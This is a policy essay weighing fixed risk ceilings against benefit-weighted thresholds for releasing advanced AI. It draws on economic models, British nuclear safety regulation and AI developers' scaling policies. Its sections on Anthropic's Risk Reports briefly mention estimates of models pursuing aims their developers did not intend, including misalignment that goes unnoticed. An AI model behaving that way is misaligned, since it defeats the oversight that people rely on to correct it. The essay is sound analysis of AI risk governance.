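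A deeper problem with inferring acceptable risks from accepted ones is that people may lack alternatives or information. A miner may take a dangerous job because it is the only one in town, and a driver may not know how often people crash. In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues therefore asked people directly what level of risk would be acceptable for each of 30 activities and technologies. The respondents, 76 members of an American civic organisation called the League of Women Voters, also judged the benefits and present risks of each.

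The answers gave Starr's method little support. Fischhoff and colleagues found almost no systematic relationship between the benefits people saw in an activity and the risks they thought it currently posed, and participants generally considered the current risks too high. However, the level of risk they called acceptable rose with the benefit. This is better evidence for a benefit-weighted threshold than Starr's, because it concerns the risks people think they should bear. But the sample was small and unrepresentative, and the pattern may not extend to catastrophes. In the Australian survey described earlier, half the respondents refused a 1% risk of catastrophe even in return for enormous benefits.

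Shipping regulators have applied this kind of relationship by using a ratio of revenue to deaths that they borrowed from aviation. According to Koessler and colleagues, the regulators chose aviation because it had good statistics and an excellent safety record.

Suppose airlines earned $1 billion in revenue for each person killed, and regulators held other industries to the same ratio. A shipping business with yearly revenue of $500 million could then cause at most one death every two years, and a business with twice the revenue could cause twice as many. The tolerated risk would rise in proportion to the benefit, as it does in the upper rows of the table, but it would start much lower. A regulator who valued each life at $10 million and applied the break-even rule would allow the first business 50 deaths a year, a hundred times the limit based on airlines. Regulators can therefore let benefits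 raise the tolerated risk while keeping it below the break-even level.

The method assumes that aviation has struck the right balance. Revenue can also overstate a benefit as well as understate it. If customers pay $1 billion for a new AI model but would otherwise have spent $900 million on a rival that is nearly as good, most of that revenue isn't a gain to society.

### Faster growth and longer lives

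The largest claimed benefits of advanced AI are rapid economic growth and much longer lives. *The A.I. Dilemma*, by the economist Charles Jones (2023), models a planner who can adopt an AI that raises growth from 2% to 10% a year but may immediately kill everyone. The planner should adopt it if the risk is below 1 − U₀/U₁, where U₀ is total welfare without the AI and U₁ is welfare with it. This is the break-even formula again, with U₁ − U₀ as the gain and U₀ as the loss. If each percentage rise in income adds almost the same amount to well-being however rich people become, the cut-off is 35%. If extra income loses its value faster, as economists often assume, the cut-off is 4.9% or 1.9%, depending on how fast. Under these last two assumptions, well-being has an upper bound, so even infinite income would raise the cut-offs only to 7.1% and 2.6%. But if AI also halved the death rate, doubling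 life expectancy to 200 years, the cut-offs with 10% growth would be 29% and 26.5%.

A cut-off of 4.9% implies that the planner values the extra growth at about a twentieth of everything humanity would lose. Longer lives matter more than extra growth because the value of additional years of healthy life falls more slowly than the value of additional dollars. Jones presents the models as a way to understand the trade-off rather than as a precise answer, and he describes the yearly extinction risks in one of them as "completely made up". According to Platypus Economics, he wrote the work before taking leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic.

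Bostrom reaches much higher limits by focusing on the life expectancy of people now alive. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette that Russell and others have made. In his view, humanity is more like a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. The patient may die in surgery but will certainly die soon without it.

His simplest calculation assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. With it, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. The gain is 1,360 years and the loss is 40, so the break-even risk is 1,360/1,400, or 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the break-even risk would still be 20/60, or 33%.

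These limits are so high because L includes only the years that living people would otherwise have had. Following the rule would mean taking even a gamble with a 96% chance of killing everyone. Bostrom doesn't claim that society should accept such odds. He notes that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die at once, and he also considers more cautious models in which later years are worth less. His analysis leaves out future generations. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic complained that the calculation assumes away almost all moral and practical problems. Someone replied that the focus on existing people may not be correct, but defended it as part of a more plausible view.

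Even existing people would disagree about the right limit. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and so have a personal interest in an earlier launch, while Jones expects poorer people to be more willing to gamble for higher living standards. But people don't always judge by their own life expectancy. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, aged 58, finds the case for racing ahead abhorrent and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom acknowledges that an old person might prefer a slower timeline for the sake of a grandchild.

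### Waiting as an alternative

Both calculations compare adopting AI with never adopting it. But B should be the gain over the best available alternative, which is often using a safer system or waiting. If a new model would save 1,000 lives a year and an existing model with little risk would save 900, the new model's benefit is 100 lives a year. A regulator who counted all 1,000 would tolerate about ten times too much risk.

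Waiting can matter even more. In the earlier case, B is 100 and L is 1,000, so the break-even risk is 9% and a system with a 5% risk passes. Now suppose that delaying a year for more safety work would cut the risk to 2% and the benefit to 95.

| Choice | Expected gain | Expected loss | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never launch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Launch now | 95 | 50 | 45 |
| Launch in a year | 93 | 20 | 73 |

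Launching now is better than never launching but much worse than waiting. Launching now instead of waiting adds a benefit of only 5, which would justify about 0.4 percentage points of extra risk rather than 3. A developer can therefore be wrong to release a system now even if it can show that the system's benefits outweigh its risks.

Jones mentions this possibility in his conclusion, where he says it may be best to delay AI until its risk can fall no further, and then to apply calculations like his. Tom Houlden later added pauses to Jones's model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*. According to a 2025 update, the code behind the table of optimal pauses contained an error, and in the corrected version pausing is best in some cases.

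Bostrom models waiting in more detail, and usually finds that the best delay is less than ten years, because people continue to die while they wait. He assumes that everyone has a one in 40 chance of dying in each year before launch, so a year's delay has to improve the odds of a successful launch by about that proportion. If the risk of catastrophe were 20%, safety work would have to bring it down to about 18% within the year. When safety progress is very slow, waiting isn't worthwhile, and when it is very fast, a short wait is enough. In many cases he prefers to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, because researchers can learn most from the actual system.

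The assumed death rate of one in 40 a year probably overstates the harm of waiting. That is 2.5%, or 200 million of the world's eight billion people, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to less than 0.8% a year. The higher rate comes from taking an average of 40 remaining years and treating everyone as equally likely to die next year, whether they are ten or ninety. With the actual rate, a fall in the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 19.4% would be enough to justify a year's delay. Many of the best delays would therefore be longer, although waiting would still harm those who die in the meantime.

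A regulator also has to consider what a delay would be like in practice. Bostrom warns that a pause might drive development to less careful countries or into secret military programmes, or last so long that it becomes a permanent ban. The world also faces dangers without advanced AI, such as war or an engineered epidemic, that AI might help to prevent. If these concerns are correct, the gain from proceeding is larger than a comparison with an orderly delay would suggest. The estimate of what would happen otherwise has to include them, but a developer needs more evidence for them than the fact that pauses sometimes fail.

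### A finite value for extinction

To use the break-even formula for extinction, someone has to assign extinction a finite value, L. If L is infinite, the break-even risk is zero and no finite benefit can justify any risk. Many people would say that adding up lost years or dollars misses what is wrong with the end of humanity. Jones's planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each individual has the same chance of dying in either case. Jones notes that many people consider extinction worse, and that their view could lead to lower cut-offs.

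Supporters of weighing can reply that anyone who permits a risk of extinction treats the loss as finite. A regulator who approves a system worth $1 billion with a risk of one in 100 million acts as though extinction were no worse than losing $100 quadrillion. Defenders of a ceiling may say they are ignoring a negligible risk rather than trading it for money, but they then have to explain why one in 100 million is negligible when the possible loss has no limit.

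Treating the loss as infinite doesn't produce a fixed ceiling either. Humanity might also become extinct without AI, so the infinite loss would appear on both sides of the comparison. The regulator would then have to choose the course with the lowest overall probability of extinction, and would approve a dangerous system if it reduced other extinction risks by more than it added. Economic benefits would matter only if the probabilities were equal.

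This reply shows that a finite value is hard to avoid, but not which value to use. When B is small beside L, someone who thinks extinction is a thousand times worse than another person does will accept only a thousandth of the risk that person would. The value of future generations is the largest source of disagreement. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more.

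Giving more weight to the future can either lower or raise the limit in Jones's calculations. In his model of infinite income, it reduces the two stricter cut-offs from 7.1% and 2.6% to 3.1% and 0.9%. But if AI also halves the death rate, both cut-offs rise to about 91%, because all future generations would live longer too. Part of this increase comes from assuming a constant birth rate, which makes the population grow faster when fewer people die. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, Jones finds that doubling everyone's lifespan would justify a risk of up to 50%.

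Both results again compare AI now with no AI ever. If humanity could have the same medical advances ten years later at a lower risk, later generations would still receive nearly all of the benefit, and launching now would mainly benefit people alive during those ten years. The more weight a regulator gives to the distant future, the smaller that gain is compared with what an early launch would put at risk. Bostrom makes a related point in a note, citing his earlier finding that very long delays can in theory be best for humanity as a whole if they make extinction less likely.

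## Rules that combine a ceiling with a weighing of benefits

A regulator can combine a fixed ceiling with a balancing test. British safety regulators have done so for decades, although they usually balance different things from the gain and loss in the break-even formula.

### The British tolerability framework

In 1987 an inquiry into the planned Sizewell B nuclear reactor recommended that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk people should have to tolerate from nuclear power. In 2001 HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended the resulting framework to all industries.

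HSE divides risks into three bands. It treats a risk in the top band as unacceptable "whatever the level of benefits", and rules out the activity unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons for the activity to continue. In the middle band, people tolerate the risk for the sake of the benefits, but the operator must assess it properly, reduce it until it is ALARP and review it periodically. In the bottom band, the risk is broadly acceptable. Regulators don't usually require further action, though the operator must still take any reasonably practicable precaution.

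The boundaries for a member of the public are the two nuclear figures given earlier, yearly risks of death of one in 10,000 and one in a million. If people living beside a reactor face a risk of one in 5,000, the operator must reduce it or, in all but exceptional cases, shut down. If new valves cut the risk to one in 50,000, the reactor can run, but the operator has to keep looking for worthwhile improvements. At one in two million, inspectors will normally turn their attention elsewhere.

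HSE deliberately combined a limit that protects everyone equally with a comparison of costs and benefits. The limit alone can lead regulators to base decisions on unrealistic worst cases, while the comparison alone puts no upper bound on the risk that someone may have to bear. HSE therefore relies mainly on equal protection in the top band and on costs and benefits below it.

These figures limit the risk to each person, so an AI regulator who used only them would miss most of the danger from catastrophes. The model in the opening example adds a one in 10,000 chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Spread over eight billion people, that is about a one in 800 million chance of death for each person, far inside the broadly acceptable band. HSE has a separate, less well-known criterion for large accidents, under which a major industrial site is intolerable if its yearly chance of killing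 50 or more people at once exceeds one in 5,000. If the tolerated probability fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for 100,000 deaths would be one in 10 million, and the model's risk would be a thousand times that limit. HSE warns, however, that this criterion may not suit very different kinds of risk.

### What ALARP weighs

The legal test behind ALARP comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a coal mine. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes the Court of Appeal's ruling that the owner must weigh the risk against "the sacrifice involved in the measures necessary for averting the risk". The owner may leave out a precaution only if the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) does not consider whether an operator can afford the precaution.

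The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, by a taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton, describes how the nuclear industry applies this test. Near the upper boundary, an operator can refuse a precaution only if it costs at least ten times the value of the safety it provides, while near the lower boundary the factor is one.

Suppose 1,000 people live near a plant, and a new cooling system would halve their risk of being killed by it for twenty years. If each person's risk is one in 10,000 a year, the system would prevent one expected death. HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million in 2001. At that value, the operator would have to install the system unless it cost more than £10 million, ten times the benefit. If each person's risk were one in a million a year, the system would prevent 0.01 expected deaths, and the operator could refuse to spend more than £10,000, an amount equal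 to the benefit.

The law is less settled than this arithmetic suggests. In 2011 a Supreme Court judge, Lord Mance, called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the statute, and lawyers disagree about whether his remark is binding. Fingleton's taskforce wanted to replace the test with simple proportionality. In the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), ministers instead promised to define gross disproportion in legislation.

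Under any of these versions, ALARP compares the cost of a precaution with the risk it removes, without weighing the benefits of the activity against the risk that remains. Suppose two AI models pose the same risk, one for writing advertisements and one for designing vaccines, and each developer could install a $2 million filter against dangerous biology questions. Under ALARP, both must install the filter if it is worth its price, and both may then go ahead if they are under the upper limit. A regulator using the break-even rule might still refuse the advertising model, because better advertisements don't justify even a small chance of an epidemic.

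The distinction becomes less clear when a precaution makes a product less useful. If the filter also blocked half of all legitimate vaccine research, the lost research would be a much larger sacrifice than the $2 million. The taskforce proposed that regulators explicitly consider whether a precaution might prevent a desirable activity. In the extreme case, this turns ALARP into a weighing of benefits, because the most effective precaution is not to release the model, which sacrifices everything the model would have achieved.

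British regulators have mostly let the government weigh the wider benefits of an activity. According to the *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, one of the new reactors at Hinkley Point could prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year, but regulators can't take this into account in individual decisions. The review says ministers should consider it when they decide which risks are tolerable. The UK government has gone further and promised to let the Office for Nuclear Regulation consider economic growth, climate and national security in its own work. If Parliament agrees, benefits will be considered both when the government defines limits and when the regulator applies them.

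International rules on radiation come closer to a true combined rule. The International Commission on Radiological Protection requires that any practice involving exposure produce a net benefit, that doses be as low as reasonably achievable, and that no individual's dose exceed a limit. British law sets that limit at 1 millisievert a year for the public. A hospital can't expose its neighbours to more than this, however many patients it cures, and even a practice that exposes people to small doses must produce a net benefit.

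### The lower of two limits

Under the combined rule for AI, the tolerated risk is the lower of the fixed ceiling and the break-even risk. If c is the ceiling, B the gain and L the loss in a catastrophe, then

tolerated risk = the smaller of c and B / (B + L).

Suppose L is 1,000 and the ceiling is 0.1%. One company has built a model that writes advertisements and has a gain of 0.05. Three other companies have built models that would speed up medical research. Each of these models has a gain of 10, but the companies have taken different amounts of care over safety.

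| System | Gain (B) | Estimated risk | Break-even risk | Fixed ceiling | Benefit-weighted threshold | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising model | 0.05 | 0.05% | 0.005% | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| Careful company's research model | 10 | 0.05% | 0.99% | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Hasty company's research model | 10 | 0.5% | 0.99% | Refuse | Allow | Refuse |
| Reckless company's research model | 10 | 2% | 0.99% | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

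All three rules allow the careful company's model and refuse the reckless company's, so they differ only over the other two.

A ceiling alone can allow a model whose expected harm exceeds its expected benefit. The advertising model's risk is half the ceiling, but its expected loss is 0.5 and its expected gain is only 0.05, so society would be better off without it. A regulator can see this without a precise forecast, because the gain would have to be ten times larger for the model to break even.

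The hasty company's model is a harder case. If the estimates are right, releasing it would bring an expected gain of about 10 and an expected loss of 5, so the combined rule gives up a net gain of about 5. A supporter of weighing would call this a serious mistake. A supporter of the ceiling can answer that the estimated risk is half the break-even risk, so the release would do more harm than good if the true risk were more than double the estimate. Experts on epidemics disagree by far more than a factor of two. The careful company's model has the same benefits, but its estimated risk could be too low by a factor of almost twenty before the release reached break-even.

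This answer would also support a benefit-weighted threshold with a large safety margin. If a regulator required the estimated risk to be no more than a tenth of the break-even risk, all four systems would get the same verdicts as under the combined rule. The two approaches differ for systems with enormous benefits. If the gain were 500, the break-even risk would be 33%, and the threshold with the margin would allow 3.3%. The combined rule would still allow only 0.1%. A safety margin accounts for mistakes in the estimates, whereas a ceiling also protects people who would object to a 3.3% chance of catastrophe even if everyone knew the figure was right.

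### Benefits that nobody can yet measure well

The combined rule requires regulators to estimate B. Caputo and colleagues describe a 2025 Oxford meeting where experts wanted benefits to count but doubted that anyone could measure them well enough yet. One difficulty is that the benefits are diffuse. AI will probably contribute to medical breakthroughs, but it is hard to estimate how likely a particular system is to help cure cancer. It is also unclear how to compare a rise in national income, or a fall in loneliness among people who talk to chatbots, with the lives that might be lost in an attack. Until measurement improves, the experts would prefer that companies and regulators concentrate on risk and harm.

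In the example, a regulator who followed this advice would apply the ceiling and postpone the last step. The hasty and reckless companies would still fail, but the advertising model would pass. That seems a small drawback if it avoids bad forecasts, although obviously trivial products might not need a forecast.

Caputo and colleagues also describe a way of including benefits that departs from the combined rule. A company would first determine its system's risk tier, and the benefits might then qualify even a high-risk system for release. The hasty company could use that option to get its model approved. Under the combined rule, a system above the ceiling is rejected whatever its benefits, and weighing benefits can only rule out more systems.

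Koessler and colleagues would also loosen the rule, but because they distrust the risk estimates. They want thresholds only to inform decisions. Under their approach, the hasty company would treat its estimate of 0.5% as a serious warning but also look at capability tests and other evidence before deciding. Thresholds could play a larger part as risk estimates improve.

This is sensible advice for someone who wants to make the best decision with poor evidence. It is less reassuring if the person deciding also wants to sell the model, since they can justify almost any release by something other than the risk estimate. As a compromise, an estimate above the ceiling could always block a release, while an estimate below it would never be enough by itself for approval. Regulators would sometimes block a safe system because of a bad estimate, but a company could not use doubts about the estimate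 to justify a release.

### A ceiling so low that benefits never matter

Critics of the combined rule can object that weighing the benefits may not affect any decision. With a ceiling of 0.1% and a loss of 1,000, the two limits are equal when the gain is about 1. The limit comes from the weighing for systems with smaller gains and from the ceiling for systems with larger ones. If the regulator lowered the ceiling to 0.001%, the two limits would be equal at a gain of about 0.01. All four systems would then exceed the ceiling and fail regardless of their benefits.

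Some proposed ceilings would have this effect on almost every important model. Under Russell's, for instance, the weighing would decide only cases below the $800 million a year calculated earlier. Safety margins lower the limit further. Caputo and colleagues recommend a margin that grows with the possible measurement error and the severity of the risk. A tenfold margin would reduce the 0.1% ceiling in the example to 0.01% in practice, and even the careful company would exceed it.

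Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) converts the one in a million boundary into a radiation dose of 0.02 millisieverts a year, less than a hundredth of what the average person in Britain already receives. Inspectors are meant to use the figure to decide when to stop asking for improvements, but the *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* found that companies and regulators had come to treat such figures as targets. Regulators lowered the dose targets in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the risk had barely changed.

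In one case, reactor designers added expensive air filters that cut emissions by a ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If that means the limit for the public, each year of filtering would lower a person's risk of fatal cancer by about one in 200 million. The taskforce wanted faster and cheaper construction, so it had reason to choose striking cases, but ONR itself acknowledged why the 2006 targets fell.

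Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) remarks that its upper limits on risk "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, the yearly risk of death for construction workers was about one in 21,000, well below the limit for workers of one in 1,000. Most of the pressure to improve came from the duty to keep risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) and from public concern about particular dangers. A ceiling can therefore serve as a backstop, set high enough that regulators settle most cases by other means.

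People who favour a ceiling because of consent may not mind if it decides every application, since they never wanted benefits to justify extra risk. The ALARP duty would still require developers below the ceiling to take worthwhile precautions. Everyone else would have reason to question the limit if it blocked every valuable system. A regulator could publish how many applications failed only because of the ceiling and what those systems were expected to achieve, and use that record when it next reviewed the limit.

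### A ceiling that regulators can raise

Such a review invites the opposite objection, that a ceiling that can be raised for large benefits is effectively a benefit-weighted threshold. If the regulator raised the ceiling from 0.1% to 0.6% because medical research models looked very promising, the hasty company's model would pass, as it would have under benefit weighting.

The current British reforms give this complaint some support. The UK government says it is not reviewing the tolerability framework or the legal dose limits. But it has asked an expert panel to define more clearly what "tolerable" and "broadly acceptable" mean for nuclear power, and it justifies the wider reforms by the need for energy, security and growth. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* predicts that some risks which might now stop a licence application may be acceptable in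 future. So the legal limits can stay the same while benefits help to loosen how regulators apply them.

A ceiling revised on a fixed schedule would still differ from a benefit-weighted threshold. Suppose a government reviews its AI ceiling every two years, publishes its estimate of the benefits of AI as a whole, and applies the new limit to every developer. It can lower the ceiling at any time but raise it only at a review. A company that finishes a model between reviews can't obtain a higher limit by promising a cure for cancer. If the model's risk is 0.5% and the ceiling is 0.1%, the company has to make the model safer or wait. Under a benefit-weighted threshold, a forecast of large enough benefits would make the 0.5% risk acceptable.

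The schedule would work less well for AI than for reactors, because a few companies build the most capable models and release new ones every few months. Officials at each review would know which companies' products a higher ceiling would allow, and those companies would lobby for it. Increases could also accumulate. Even if the government could at most double the ceiling at each review, five reviews could take it from 0.1% to 3.2%.

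The government could guard against this by setting an outer limit in legislation and letting the regulator revise only a stricter working limit below it. British nuclear law has a similar structure, with legal dose limits in regulations and ONR's stricter targets in its Safety Assessment Principles, which are guidance. Burges Salmon's *ONR launches consultation on updated Safety Assessment Principles* (2026) reports that the regulator consulted the public on a new version from July to September 2026 and expects to publish it in December.

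Whoever drafts the ceiling would also have to decide how to handle exceptional cases. HSE's framework allows for them even in the top band, and every developer of a powerful model could claim to qualify. If the law permits exceptions, it would have to define them before any company applies and specify that large expected benefits are not a sufficient reason to grant one. Otherwise, a hasty company could use an exception to get around the ceiling.

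## What AI developers and laws do with benefits now

Neither the leading developers' safety policies nor the main AI laws state a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. Anthropic and Meta weigh benefits when they decide whether to release a model. OpenAI and Google DeepMind ask whether safeguards have reduced the risk enough, so benefits mainly affect how they restrict a model. Lawmakers in Europe, California and New York let developers choose their own limits and give them no rule for weighing benefits.

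### Anthropic's new test

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has changed its test most clearly. In version 2.2 of its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised in May 2025 to take measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". It could deploy a model if either the model's capabilities were far enough below the policy's capability thresholds, or the company had installed stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, and checked that the model needed nothing stronger. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had also committed to pausing if it could not meet the policy's requirements.

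Neither condition mentioned benefits. If the model in the opening example had crossed the threshold for biological weapons, Anthropic could have released it only with the safeguards, however much it might speed up vaccine research. The estimated risk of one in 10,000 would not have determined whether Anthropic could release it either, because the policy gave no figure for an acceptable level of risk.

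Anthropic replaced this policy on 24 February 2026. In the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic writes that it aims to "make sure that the benefits of our models exceed their costs" from the perspective of the world at large. It kept the sentence in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the revision of 8 July. Read literally, the stated aim is the break-even rule. Anthropic doesn't say how large a surplus of benefits it requires.

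Anthropic recommends something stricter for the industry as a whole. It wants every developer to make a strong argument that using or stealing a model will not make individuals and small teams "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" with known types of chemical and biological weapons. A developer could not satisfy that test by pointing to medical research, so it resembles a fixed ceiling, although "significantly" is not defined numerically. Anthropic expects to meet this standard continuously. But it says of its recommendations in general that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", and it makes no guarantee about safety for AI that can automate AI research.

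Anthropic therefore supports something like a risk ceiling for all AI developers while applying a benefit-weighted test to itself. These positions are consistent if one company's restraint achieves little when its rivals don't hold back.

### How Anthropic's Risk Reports reach a decision

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models. Its specialists first estimate the risk that each kind of threat still poses after safeguards, and then assess the overall risk. The company then makes a "risk-benefit determination", in which it must explain whether and why it believes the risks are "justified by corresponding benefits". The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision and inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission.

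The policy requires reasons but no calculation. For the model in the opening example, a report could describe the chance of an epidemic as low and the prospects for vaccine research as excellent, then conclude that the research benefits justify the risk. Readers could disagree, but they would have no formula to check the conclusion against.

In its first report, of February 2026, Anthropic devoted about four pages to the benefits of "operating as a frontier AI company" and less than one to the overall assessment and determination. It grouped the benefits under three headings: choosing especially beneficial uses of AI, making safer practices practical, and informing the world about AI. The last two come from having a safety-minded company among the leading developers, and would hardly change if Anthropic never released one particular model.

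Counting benefits across a whole company can hide a bad decision about one model. Suppose Anthropic's existing models bring benefits of 100 and expected harm of 10, and a new model would add benefits of 1 and expected harm of 5. The company would still pass easily, with total benefits of 101 and expected harm of 15, even though the new model's expected harm exceeds its benefits. The policy partly guards against this by calling for a separate assessment of each model a report covers, but Anthropic can analyse similar models together.

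The second report came out in August. The central claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) are in words rather than numbers, although Anthropic (2026) had described these reports as documents that "quantify risk". For example, the company calls the expected harm from known misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) "low", and it calls severe, pervasive misalignment that it has failed to notice "very unlikely". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its broad estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It had no plan to release an internal model that appeared to be stronger than its best product, but it wasn't slowing development broadly.

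Because Anthropic's new policy has no numerical ceiling on risk, outsiders can't check whether the risk is still under a limit after it rises. They can only judge whether Anthropic's explanation is still convincing.

The evidence on benefits is also hard to weigh. In its *Public Benefit Report*, Anthropic (2026) says that Claude designed small proteins of the kind used in early drug development and helped the World Health Organization's Africa office produce a report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a day. It also says security specialists used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. Even if this account is accurate, a regulator who wanted to compare these achievements with ten expected deaths would need to know how many lives the faster reporting saved, and how much of the work people could have done with another company's model.

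Outside reviewers could test such claims. Anthropic must obtain an external review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model (one that crosses its threshold for automating AI research) and the public version omits information a safety researcher would consider important. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases. Reviewers must examine the quality of the reasoning and the information about risk, and must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The policy doesn't specifically require them to check the estimate of benefits, but they may do so.

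### What Anthropic promises about competitors

Anthropic can argue that its models add little marginal risk, given what other developers are doing. If that argument plays a major part in a decision to proceed, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. If Anthropic also judges the risk from the whole industry to be high, it must compare its models and safeguards with those of its competitors, describe its efforts to secure regulation, and explain the benefits of continuing.

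Those benefits may include the company's "ability to contribute to AI safety research and policy development". The argument is reasonable, since a safety-minded developer with no advanced models would probably have less influence. But it applies to almost every release, because almost all of them help the company stay among the leading developers.

Whether Anthropic promises to delay also depends on its competitors. If it has a highly capable model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon follow, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If only one competitor adopts a better precaution that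 Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead and needs nine months to contain the risk. If it regards a two-month lead as insignificant, it could resume after four months with five months of safety work unfinished. During those four months, the model's benefits would not affect the company's decision to wait, so it would be applying something close to a fixed ceiling.

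Such a lead may be rare. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that American AI companies are seldom more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether any of the three situations applies. In April 2026, version 3.1 clarified that the company might also pause in other circumstances, but didn't require it to.

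### Defenders and critics of the change

Explaining the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) says the old policy pushed it to build stronger safeguards and encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. It gives three reasons why the approach could not continue. The first is that capability tests had become ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time it ended.

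The second reason is that governments had become less interested in safety and more interested in growth. The third is that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND found that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to comply with its own policy, but it says this would have defeated the purpose.

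PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as telling Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some people. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones.

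Critics reply that people had relied on those commitments. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit promise that outsiders should hold the company to. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that abandoning the commitments makes future agreements between companies and governments harder, though he credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly. In a companion article, he calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time and its central standard is a "strong argument".

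A policy can reveal more about risk while doing less to limit it. Mowshowitz was more favourable about the results after reading the 186-page August report. He wrote that he had been wrong to doubt the reports, since Anthropic had disclosed alarming information that it could have withheld.

Anthropic's reasons explain why it dropped the unconditional pause better than they explain why it adopted the new test. If rivals will build dangerous models anyway, a company has reason to consider what its own restraint would achieve. But it could do so without counting medical or economic benefits, which Anthropic promises not to count when it is far ahead. If anything, ambiguous tests justify a larger safety margin, and they don't make benefits easier to estimate.

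### A number that still required judgement

Anthropic has also revised its capability thresholds. In version 3.0, the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons covered models that could significantly help expert teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. By version 3.4, the threshold required only damage comparable to that of COVID-19, but the model also had to be able to replace one of the few specialists such a project would need. The lower damage level makes the threshold easier to cross, while the specialist requirement makes it harder. Anthropic says it made the changes to track the threat better, and gives no sign that benefits influenced the wording.

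Since version 3.1, Anthropic has defined its threshold for automated AI research partly by a number, a doubling of the rate of AI progress. If developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods in a year, effective scale grows ninefold. At double that rate, they make two years of progress in one, and effective scale grows 81-fold. Under version 3.4, it must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

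*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how hard this was to apply. In August, Anthropic reported a less than twofold acceleration. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not.

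On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a model and the other the pace of research. Zinner notes that some of the forecasts behind the decision remain confidential.

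Anthropic deserves some credit for announcing before it went public that it had crossed a threshold requiring more safety work. But the episode suggests that a numerical limit on the probability of catastrophe would not end arguments about discretion. Progress in AI is much easier to measure than the probability of an epidemic, yet experts with access to the same private data could not say with confidence whether the company had crossed the threshold.

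### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the High level if it could amplify existing routes to such harm, and the Critical level if it could open new ones. Before releasing a High model, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also requires safeguards during development.

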